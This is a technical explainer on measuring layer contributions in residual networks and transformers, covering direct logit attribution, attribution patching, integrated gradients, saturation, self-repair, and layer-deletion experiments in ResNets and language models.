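An update u(l) can affect the output in two ways. It can have a *direct effect*, because it remains in the residual stream that the final matrix reads, and an *indirect effect*, because later layers also read it and compute different updates as a result. The *total effect* is the two together. Skipping, ablation and ordinary patching all measure total effects, since the later layers run on the altered state.

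The direct effect on a logit difference is a dot product:

direct effect of layer l = u(l) · (w_Paris − w_Rome)

where w_Paris is the column of the final matrix that produces the logit of "Paris". Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. One forward pass gives it for every layer, provided one treats the scaling factor in the final normalisation step as a constant. It splits the logits into parts without intervening on anything, so it tests neither necessity nor sufficiency. To separate the paths by intervention, researchers use *path patching*, which feeds the replaced activation to one chosen later component and leaves the others with the original.

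An early layer that computes inputs for later layers may have a large total effect and no direct effect. The two effects can also have opposite signs. Later layers can also offset most of a direct effect. If removing an update has a direct effect of −1.0 and later layers make up 0.9 of it, the total effect is −0.1.

### Estimating effects from gradients

The simplest gradient method, *gradient times activation*, multiplies each activation by the derivative of M with respect to it and adds up the products:

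a · ∂M/∂a ≈ M(a) − M(0)

The right-hand side is the effect of zero ablation, so the score is a first-order estimate of it. *Attribution patching* does the same for patching. If a′ is the activation's value in the other run, then

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a ≈ M(a′) − M(a)

Researchers can estimate the effect of corrupting a component using the gradient from the clean run, or the effect of restoring one using the gradient from the corrupted run.

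Attribution patching is attractive because it takes less compute than activation patching, which needs a full extra forward pass for every layer and position (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026). Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and activation patching would need a separate pass for each. Attribution patching scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives. The saving matters little for ranking only 32 layers at one token, because activation patching then takes 32 extra passes per pair of prompts.

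*Integrated gradients* uses the gradient at many points. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to attribute a prediction to input features such as pixels, but it works for hidden activations too. One picks a baseline a′, moves in a straight line from a′ to a, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂M(a′ + α(a − a′))/∂aᵢ dα

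The scores add up to M(a) − M(a′), a property called *completeness*, so they account for the whole change in the output between the baseline and the actual activations.

If a is a layer's state at every token and a′ is the same layer's state on a corrupted prompt, completeness makes the scores add up to M(clean run) − M(corrupted run) for every layer, so the totals can't be used to rank layers. Integrated gradients on full states can still show how the contribution is distributed within a layer. To compare layers, one has to apply the method to updates or to single tokens, or compare something other than the total.

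*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews the proofs that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain sets of axioms. It cautions that the method still rests on assumptions, because each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where two methods disagree. The output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while a method that averages over the orders in which the two inputs could change gives each of them half. They consider a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

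| Measurement | Acts on | Tests | Cost for L layers, one token | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a layer | Update | Necessity | L forward passes | Any |
| Zero, mean or resample ablation | Update or state | Necessity | L forward passes, plus any needed to get the replacement values | Any |
| Patching, corrupted into clean | Update or state | Necessity | L + 2 forward passes | Any |
| Patching, clean into corrupted | Update or state | Sufficiency | L + 2 forward passes | Any |
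| Direct logit attribution | Update | Neither | 1 forward pass | Linear in the logits |
| Gradient times activation | Update or state | Estimates necessity | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Differentiable |
| Attribution patching | Update or state | Estimates either, depending on the run | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass | Differentiable |
| Integrated gradients, S steps | Update or state | Divides up the change from the baseline | About S forward and S backward passes per layer | Differentiable |

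### Why gradients and interventions disagree

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but removing an update is usually a large change. For example, a network's final state might be a single number z, and its output the probability σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function. The state is −4 before the last layer, which adds 12 to give 8. The output is σ(8) = 0.9997. Without the layer it would be σ(−4) = 0.018, so the ablation effect is 0.98. The derivative of σ at 8 is only 0.00034, because the curve is almost flat there. Gradient times activation therefore gives 12 × 0.00034 = 0.004, about 240 times smaller than the ablation effect. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero for the update gives 0.98, as completeness requires.

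This problem is called *saturation*. Gradient times activation makes the opposite error where the curve is steep. If the state is −12 before the layer and 0 after it, ablation lowers the output by 0.5, while gradient times activation gives 12 × 0.25 = 3, which is more than a probability can change.

With the logit z as the metric, ablation and gradient times activation both give 12 in either case. A gradient-based ranking on probabilities and an ablation ranking on logits may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the layers. But a better metric doesn't remove saturation inside a network. When Mattsson and colleagues applied their randomisation test to a single pair of sigmoid neurons, the information passed between them peaked at a connection weight of about 2.7 and then fell, because larger weights saturate the second neuron.

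In transformers, attention weights saturate in the same way. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching greatly underestimated the effects of many components that determine these weights. They got better estimates by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only from that point on. They attributed other underestimates to direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total from 0.1 to 0.01.

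Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive the general form of the error. If δ is the change in the activation, then

true effect − first-order estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, which describes how the output curves as the activation changes. This curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component itself and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04), so corrections based on the component alone can make the estimate worse.

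Zhang and Wang suggest dividing the size of the curvature term by that of the first-order estimate and distrusting any estimate where the ratio exceeds about 0.3. In the sigmoid example the ratio is 6, far above that threshold. But adding the curvature term raises the estimate only from 0.004 to 0.028, because the change is too large for an approximation made at one point. For such cases they divide the change into several steps and correct the estimate at each one.

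They tested this on attention heads and neurons in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model completes a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to".

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One curvature correction | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
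|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run (about 25 GPU-days) |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

The correction works well on the names task in GPT-2 and Llama. The errors stay large on factual recall, and curvature may not fully explain them. With enough steps, both multi-step methods should converge on the true effect of patching a single component, but on factual recall they agree closely with each other and remain far from the true effect.

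Attribution patching can still be useful for making a shortlist. The correlation between its rankings and the true ones ranged from 0.35 to 0.72 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order). But it can badly misplace individual components. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues recommend running the approximation first, then checking the top candidates with real patching.

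### Contributions and activations in ResNet-50

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to the hidden layers of ResNet-50, a network with residual connections that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Each of its layers consists of channels, and each channel detects one pattern across the whole image. They used the logit of the predicted class as M and calculated every channel's contribution in selected layers for 50,000 images.

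At every layer, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations, and more so with depth. A highly active channel may be lowering the score of the predicted class, because contributions can be negative even though activations in this network cannot. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some places in the image tended to have large negative ones at others, but this link weakened in later layers.

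Melander and colleagues then looked for groups of channels that tend to contribute together and, for comparison, groups that tend to be active together. To test whether channels in the contribution groups were necessary for recognising the class "black widow", they removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the two most relevant groups. Accuracy on black widows fell greatly, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. To test sufficiency, they kept only the selected channels, which left a network that could recognise little besides black widows. Across all 1,000 classes, groups based on contributions passed both tests with fewer channels than groups based on activations. Removing channels became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network.

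The contribution groups also correlated more strongly with the image classes, especially in intermediate layers, but this is weaker evidence than the removal tests, which check the selected channels by intervention. Contributions are calculated from the logit of the predicted class, so they depend on the network's answer in a way that activations do not. The approach worked less well on a vision transformer, where removing the selected channels had less effect. The study also compares channels within layers, and activation size does not measure usable information, so it does not compare how much information each layer holds with how much that layer affects the output.

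### Causes that a single intervention misses

Even a perfectly done ablation can miss a real cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) attributes this to the *counterfactual theory of causation*, which ablation relies on. On this theory, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second.

The theory has trouble with *overdetermination*, where an effect has several causes that would each have been enough. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so the shattering depends on neither rock. In the sigmoid example, suppose two layers each add 12 to a starting state of −4, for a total of 20. Removing either layer leaves a state of 8 and lowers the probability by 0.0003, while removing both lowers it by 0.98. In an ablation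 profile built one layer at a time, neither layer would appear to matter.

Other tests do find the two layers. When both are removed, restoring either one raises the probability by 0.98. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero for both updates, assigns 0.49 to each layer. Mueller therefore recommends both removing a component where it is active and injecting a high activation where it isn't. Removing components in groups would also work, but the number of possible groups grows too fast to try them all.

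In a related case, *preemption*, a backup cause acts only if the main one fails. Researchers have found this in language models, in the form of self-repair. Mueller concedes that nobody has demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up. In the example, the logit would indeed fall by 12 for each layer removed. So the danger is greatest with metrics that saturate, such as probability and accuracy.

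The second difficulty is that counterfactual dependence is not *transitive*. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, a layer may strongly influence a later layer that matters for the output, yet have little effect on the output itself.

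This can hide how a network builds up a result. An earlier study looked for the features that help Pythia-70M, a small language model, continue numbered lists. It found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but no earlier features leading up to it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as M, instead of the model's output, and found a chain of earlier features that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

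It is safer to assume transitivity when all information must pass through the intermediate step. Mueller suggests that a full residual state could be such a bottleneck. Residual connections carry information around a single layer's update, so rankings based on updates are more vulnerable to failures of transitivity than rankings based on states.

### States the network never produces

An intervention may also put the network into a state that no input would cause, and then the measured effect may reveal little about how the network normally works. Zero ablation is the obvious example, but mean ablation can have the same problem. Mueller cites a case in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, a value the activations never take. Integrated gradients can have this problem too, because its intermediate points lie between two real states and may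 not be states the network can produce.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured how far three common interventions take a network from its natural states. One shifts the state along the difference between two averages, another replaces the state with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (a model that rebuilds it from a small number of features), and the third swaps a learned part of the state between inputs. All three produced states that were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. This could happen even when the intervention produced the expected behaviour.

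The method used to corrupt a prompt can greatly affect a causal profile. Zhang and Nanda showed this for causal tracing, the noise-based method behind ROME's choice of layer. They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring the updates of five adjacent feed-forward networks at a time. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the peak was barely visible. Across different numbers of adjacent layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

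They suspect that the noise disrupts the network's normal mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, for example, an attention head that helps with the names task on ordinary prompts appeared to hurt performance under noise. They recommend replacing tokens instead, because both prompts are then of a kind the model could normally receive, but they don't dismiss the results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, replacing tokens gave the sharper peak. The amount of noise also matters, because according to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is even slightly weaker than in the original method.

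## How residual connections affect both measurements

### The final state as a sum

Residual connections mix the work of many layers in a single vector, which probes then read and interventions then change. For a network with L layers, the final state is

h(L) = h(0) + u₁(h(0)) + u₂(h(1)) + … + u_L(h(L−1))

Here u_l(h(l−1)) is the update u(l), written to show that layer l computes it from the state it receives.

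Because the layers only add, what one layer writes stays readable until a later update cancels it. Suppose layer 3 adds +1 along some direction for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. If no later update touches that direction, a linear probe will find the sentiment there at layer 4, at layer 20 and at the last layer. The probe can therefore score well at layer 20 because of what layer 3 added. A later update along the same direction can also leave the information intact. If it adds 5 for every review, positive and negative reviews stay just as far apart, and the probe only needs a different threshold. To erase the sentiment, a later layer has to subtract an amount that depends on the sentiment.

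Probing u(l) instead of h(l) removes much of this inherited credit, but some can remain because a layer can read the sentiment from the state and write a second copy.

The same formula shows why it is hard to separate the layers by intervening on them. Removing layer 3's update, u(3), also changes the states that layers 4 to L use to compute their own updates.

### A network small enough to work by hand

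Let the state of a three-layer network be a pair of numbers (a, o). The variable of interest is a, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The other number, o, starts at 0, and its final value is the output. Layer 1 adds 1.0a to o, layer 2 adds 0.1a, and layer 3 adds nothing. For a = +1, the state goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1.0), then to (1, 1.1), and stays there, so the output is 1.1. For a = −1, the output is −1.1.

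A probe reads *a* perfectly from every state, since *a* is one of the state's two coordinates. Replacing the whole state at any layer with the one from a run with the opposite *a* flips the output. The effect of skipping an update, however, depends on the layer. Without layer 1's update the output is 0.1*a*, a change of 91%. Without layer 2's it is 1.0*a*, a change of 9%, and without layer 3's it doesn't change.

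In this network, reading the state and intervening on it give the same flat profile across layers, and only intervening on the updates ranks the layers. The disagreement comes from comparing states with updates and shouldn't be attributed to a general difference between information and causation.

We can also change one coordinate and leave the other alone. Changing a from +1 to −1 before layer 1 gives an output of −1.1. Making the change after layer 1 gives 0.9, because only layer 2 still uses a. After layer 2, the change has no effect because no remaining layer uses a, although it can still be read perfectly from the first coordinate. A probe may rely on that coordinate, on o, or on both.

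Suppose that layer 3 adds 1.1a − o instead of nothing. In an ordinary run, layer 3 receives o = 1.1a, so its update is 0. All the states are the same as before for both inputs, so any probe would give the same results on both networks. But if we skip layer 1, layer 3 receives o = 0.1a and adds the missing 1.0a. If we skip layer 2, it adds the missing 0.1a. Skipping layer 3 changes nothing, because its update was already 0. Ablating any one layer therefore has an effect of zero.

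Gradients don't reveal the problem either. The output is o + (1.1a − o), where o is the input to layer 3, so the derivative of the output with respect to o is 1 − 1 = 0. Gradient times activation is therefore 0 for layers 1 and 2, and it is 0 for layer 3 because that layer's update is 0. Only a joint intervention reveals layer 1's contribution. Removing layers 1 and 3 together leaves an output of 0.1a, a change of 91%.

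| Measurement | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on the state, both networks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe accuracy on the update, both networks | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Swapping the whole state, both networks | Flips output | Flips output | Flips output |
| Direct effect for a = +1, both networks | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Skipping the layer when layer 3 adds nothing | 91% | 9% | 0% |
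| Skipping the layer when layer 3 repairs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Skipping it and the repairing layer 3 | 91% | 9% | 0% |

The zeros in the second-to-last row correctly show that a single layer can be deleted without harm, but they are wrong as a measure of which layer produces the output in an ordinary run. The probe on updates gives layers 1 and 2 the same score, even though layer 1 writes ten times as much, because without noise a classifier can separate +0.1 from −0.1 as easily as +1 from −1.

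### Why depth alone does not make early layers more sensitive

There is an argument that early layers must have more influence on the output, because everything they write passes through all the later ones. It starts from how a small change to one state carries over to the next. Since h(l) = h(l−1) + u_l(h(l−1)), differentiating gives

∂h(l)/∂h(l−1) = I + J_l

The identity matrix I comes from the residual connection, and J_l, the *Jacobian* of the update, is the matrix of derivatives of u_l with respect to the state that layer l receives. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change at layer k on the final state is the product

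∂h(L)/∂h(k) = (I + J_L)(I + J_{L−1}) … (I + J_{k+1})

A change at layer 1 is multiplied by L − 1 factors, while a change at the last layer is multiplied by none. In *AG-REPA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use this product to motivate their choice of layers in an audio generator, but concede that it does not prove that early layers are always more sensitive.

They are right to concede it, because the factor 1 + J_l can shrink a change as well as enlarge it. If every J_l acts as multiplication by 0.1 in a single direction, ten layers multiply a change in that direction by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If every J_l multiplies by −0.1 instead, the result is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so a change made before the ten layers has less effect than the same change made after them. A single J_l of −1 removes the change whatever the other layers do. The repairing layer in the worked network does this to o, so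 a change to o after layer 1 never reaches the output, while the same change after layer 3 reaches it in full.

The product also leaves out the size of what a layer writes. To a first approximation, removing u(k) changes the output metric M by

−g · (I + J_L) … (I + J_{k+1}) u(k)

where g is the gradient of M with respect to the final state. An early layer with a large multiplier but a small update can therefore matter less than a late layer with a large update. The approximation itself may fail when the update is large, for the same reasons that gradient attribution fails. So the argument gives researchers a reason to measure the sensitivity of early layers, but the answer has to come from the measurement.

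### Where the chain of layers breaks

The data processing inequality requires a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. Alomrani's objection that residual connections break this chain applies to layer updates but not to layer states. The chain also breaks inside a single block.

A residual block in an image classifier might take a state x, compute an intermediate result m = g(x) with one convolution, apply a second convolution f, and output y = x + f(m). If x contains two bits and m keeps only one, the other can still reach y through the residual connection. So x → m → y is not a Markov chain, and y can contain more information about the input than m does.

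Between whole blocks the chain is intact, since y includes whatever the residual connection carries past the convolutions.

The same division applies to a transformer if one takes the states of all tokens together. The state before attention, the state between attention and the feed-forward network, and the state after the feed-forward network form a chain. The attention output alone and the hidden neurons of the feed-forward network are not part of this chain. A researcher who probes those neurons layer by layer may see information disappear and come back, although no layer has recomputed it. In the worked network, layer 3's update contains no information about a, but the state after that update determines a completely.

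### Deleting layers from image classifiers

The experiments that made people doubt the importance of single layers date from 2016. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, began by substituting each state into the next. For three blocks this gives

h(3) = h(0) + u₁(h(0)) + u₂(h(0) + u₁(h(0))) + u₃(…)

At every block, a signal can go through the update or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. If the blocks are nonlinear, the paths are a way of picturing the network, because the second block's update, u₂, acts on a sum and its output can't be split into one part per path. But the decomposition is exact for gradients. With three blocks, the product (I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁), where each J is the Jacobian of a block's update, expands into eight terms, from I, which skips every block, to J₃J₂J₁, which goes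 through all of them.

In a 110-layer residual network trained to classify small images into ten classes, deleting one of the 54 blocks without retraining usually made no noticeable difference. Only deleting a block that reduces the image's resolution had an effect, and it was modest. In a 15-layer plain network of the VGG type, which has no residual connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, was about as resilient as the 110-layer one.

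The error rose gradually as Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks. With 10 of the 54 gone, it was still only around 20%, but with 20 gone, performance dropped severely. Performance also worsened gradually as they shuffled the order of the blocks. So a flat profile from single deletions didn't mean the blocks were dispensable as a group.

"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" tested which paths matter in training by sampling paths of each length and measuring the gradient that reached the input. The most common paths go through about half of the blocks, and over 95% of all paths go through 19 to 35. But the gradient shrank roughly exponentially with every block on the path. After weighting by the number of paths of each length, nearly all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which are 0.45% of the total. A network trained mostly on paths of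 this length, with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, had an error of 5.96%. The same network trained with all blocks active had an error of 6.10%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Short paths also survive deletions better. Deleting one block removes half of all paths but leaves 91% of five-block paths and 69% of 17-block paths. After ten deletions, about 34% of the five-block paths and 1.5% of the 17-block paths remain.

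Veit and colleagues conclude that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, which adds up the outputs of several smaller networks. The contrast with the plain network also supports a more modest interpretation. In both networks, deleting a layer means passing its input unchanged to the next layer, which does little harm if the deleted layer was close to copying its input anyway.

*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (Yu and Tomasi, 2019) shows that a simplified residual network, with one convolution per block, can be turned into a plain network that computes exactly the same function by adding 1 to each weight that connects a channel to itself. A plain network could therefore have the same resilient weights, but training from small random weights doesn't end up near them. In a 32-layer example, training changed the residual network's weights by much less than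 1, so the network stayed close to its starting state, in which each block roughly copies its input.

They also used Jacobians to compare how strongly a block passes on its actual input with how strongly it passes on random noise of the same magnitude. A block that only copies its input would score 1. In a 20-layer network, the fifth of nine blocks scored 0.20 with its residual connection, while the corresponding plain block scored 0.00000027. The plain block's score is so close to zero that it may mostly reflect the normalisation inside the block, which can make the output nearly independent of the input's magnitude.

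### Self-repair in language models

Copying and redundancy would explain why a deletion does little, but researchers found that later layers in language models also change their behaviour in response to the deletion. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For every attention and feed-forward update at the last token, they measured the direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They also measured the total effect by replacing the update with its value on 15 other prompts.

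For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, and the two were only weakly correlated except in the late layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation removes a layer's own contribution and can also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

McGrath and colleagues compared each later layer's direct effect before and after ablating an earlier layer. When they ablated the attention update of layer 18 on one prompt, the attention update of layer 20 contributed more to the same answer's logit. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grows new heads when it loses one. They also found feed-forward updates in late layers that normally lower the top answer's logit. When the attention layers supported that answer less, these updates lowered its logit less.

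The two responses were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would have a total effect of about 0.3. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, while the very last layers had only direct effects because few layers were left to respond. An ablation profile of this model therefore understates the middle layers most, and McGrath and colleagues warn that important components are more likely to be robust to ablation.

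Their two toy models resemble the repairing layer in the worked network. In one, a later component adds −x, erasing the x that an earlier component wrote. In the other, the later component adds nothing when x has its usual value and otherwise supplies the missing amount. The repairing layer's update, 1.1a − o, does both, because −o erases and 1.1a replaces. Repair in real networks is less complete, so an ablation profile still contains some signal.

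Nobody had trained the model to withstand such damage. Researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused similar backup behaviour in GPT-2, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks with backups. They studied one model on one kind of task and ablated whole attention or feed-forward layers, so the percentages may not hold in other cases.

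### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Whole layers of a language model are nearly as expendable as the blocks of an image classifier. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the single-deletion experiment on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised the model's uncertainty about the next token.

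Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended this to four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted each layer in turn and swapped neighbouring layers, so that layer 8, for example, ran before layer 7. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust. But intervening on the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some of the operations can happen in either order.

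Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four overlapping stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deleting or swapping layers does great damage |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the context | Probing accuracy and patching importance rise, with little progress towards the next token |
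| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features and candidates that no longer fit | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

In the feature-engineering stage, the information profile and the causal profile rise together, so residual connections don't necessarily make the two diverge. But the evidence in this row of the table comes largely from other researchers' work. The evidence for rising probe accuracy comes from a study of places and dates, and the evidence for patching and steering comes from studies of sentiment, truth and simple tasks. Lad and colleagues did not measure both profiles on the same variable in the same model. For this row, they found that intermediate states in this stage, when converted into token scores with the model's final matrix, are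 still far from the eventual prediction.

The middle layers that score well on patching are also among those that one can delete with little effect on performance. These findings are compatible because patching a state replaces everything the network has accumulated at that position, while deleting a layer removes only one update. Layer 12 of a 24-layer model could therefore matter a great deal when measured by patching and hardly matter when measured by deletion.

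Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 withstands layer deletions better than Pythia partly because it trained with dropout, and partly because each of its layers contains fewer parameters. They couldn't separate these explanations with the models they had.

### What late layers affect

A layer can also matter for some outputs and not others. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems and recorded how much each later layer's update changed. They took the largest change over all tokens and problems to avoid missing a layer that matters only occasionally.

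Skipping a layer in the first half of the network substantially changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later updates but affected the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier one, so the late layers seem to do important work mostly independently of one another. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect only on later ones, skipping most layers in the second half had barely any effect. A causal profile for the output would therefore depend on whether one ablates at the position of the prediction or at the positions before it.

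The size of the updates changes at about the same depth. Relative to the state they are added to, the updates are fairly constant in the first half of the network, shrink around the middle, and grow again only in the last few layers. Part of this decline is expected, because the state gets longer as layers add to it, while each layer normalises its input and, at the start of training, produces updates of the same typical length. An update of length 1 is half the length of a state of length 2 but a tenth of the length of a state of length 10. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calls each layer's shrinking share dilution. Dilution also affects anything that reads the state. An unrestricted linear probe can undo the scaling with larger weights, but a probe with a penalty on large weights may score lower at a later layer, even if no layer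 has overwritten the information.

Csordás and colleagues also replaced one token's state with an average state from a given layer onwards, in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On an arithmetic problem, this changed the answer when the replacement started in the first half of the network but had minimal effect when it started in the second half. They found the same pattern with integrated gradients. Yet the late states of this model still distinguish the prompts in Nikolaou and colleagues' collision test. These results suggest that late states retain much about the input that the remaining layers no longer use, though the Csordás test covers only a few prompts.

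Whether a model can do without the second half of its layers depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing half of a model's layers barely changed its score on a general knowledge test but did affect its performance in mathematics.

### Neighbouring layers that undo each other

In self-repair experiments, later layers respond to artificial damage. A related response occurs in undisturbed runs and limits the rule that information stays readable once a layer has written it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the direction of every pair of layer updates over about 100,000 tokens of text. It used *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the updates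 of adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. If the two updates are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first wrote. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other in this way.

The pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, and training produces it. In OLMo 7B, it was missing after 5% of training, began to appear by 21%, and then grew stronger.

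Opposed directions could have a common cause, so Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's update up or down before the next layer received it. The opposition grew almost linearly with the size of the update. When they removed the update, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the missing update instead of against it, especially in early layers. This looks like self-repair, although they caution that it may come from a separate mechanism and that removing an update creates a state that doesn't normally occur in the model.

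They then computed the Jacobian J of the next layer, made it symmetric, and looked at its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue gives the layer's response to a change in one direction, as a multiple of that change. The residual connection adds this response to the original change, so the change is multiplied by 1 plus the eigenvalue. In the directions where the previous update was largest, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5. At −1 the next layer removes the change, as layer 3 does to o in the worked network, and at 0.5 it amplifies the change by half. Adjacent layers that did not oppose each other had a cluster at 0 instead, which leaves the change as it was.

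Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as one layer proposing candidates and the next rejecting some of them. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer, with more context, would remove the two that don't fit. They haven't tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a probe at a single layer can detect a proposal that is gone one layer later, so its score would be weak evidence of what reaches the output.

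The pattern of correction between neighbouring layers was absent in GPT-2 and in Microsoft's Phi models. Lad and colleagues found that GPT-2 is nonetheless robust to layer deletion, so this correction can't be the general reason for that robustness.

### Networks that do not simply add

Some recent models replace the plain sum, and then "the state after layer l" and "skipping layer l" need new definitions. In *Attention Residuals*, which the Kimi Team introduced in 2026, each layer receives a weighted average of everything written before it. With u(0) for the embedding, the input of layer l is

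x(l) = α_{l,0} u(0) + α_{l,1} u(1) + … + α_{l,l−1} u(l−1)

Layer l weights each earlier update by comparing a learned vector of its own with a normalised copy of that update (*Depth Memory*, 2026). These weights add up to 1, whereas in an ordinary residual network each weight would be 1 for every layer and every input. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) contrasts a single running state, which compresses all earlier updates, with separate sources that later layers can still retrieve.

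Attention Residuals therefore change how overwriting works. Suppose layer 1 writes +1 along some direction and layer 2 writes −1. In the ordinary sum they cancel, and no later layer can recover either. With Attention Residuals, a layer that gives them equal weight receives 0, but a later layer with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 receives 0.8. Information can be missing from one layer's input and present in the next, so the inputs x(1), x(2) and so on don't form a Markov chain, although the complete set of stored updates does. A probe profile based on the layer inputs can therefore dip and recover.

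Ablation also becomes ambiguous, because zeroing an update and dropping it have the same effect in an ordinary sum but can have different effects in a weighted average. If a layer averages updates of 2 and 4 with equal weight, its input is 3. Setting the second update to zero while keeping the weights gives 1, whereas dropping it and raising the remaining weight to 1 gives 2.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large language model that uses a less resource-intensive version of the design, with transformer layers grouped into blocks of four. Updates within a block add up in the ordinary way, and each layer sets weights only for the current partial sum and the preceding blocks. Researchers could apply the ordinary sum-of-updates formula inside such a block but not across blocks.

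*Hyper-Connections* keep the addition but carry several residual streams in parallel. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) describes the variant with input-dependent weights. If the rows of a matrix Y are the streams, a layer reads a mixture r = AY, computes its update F(r), and writes it back:

new Y = BY + C F(r)

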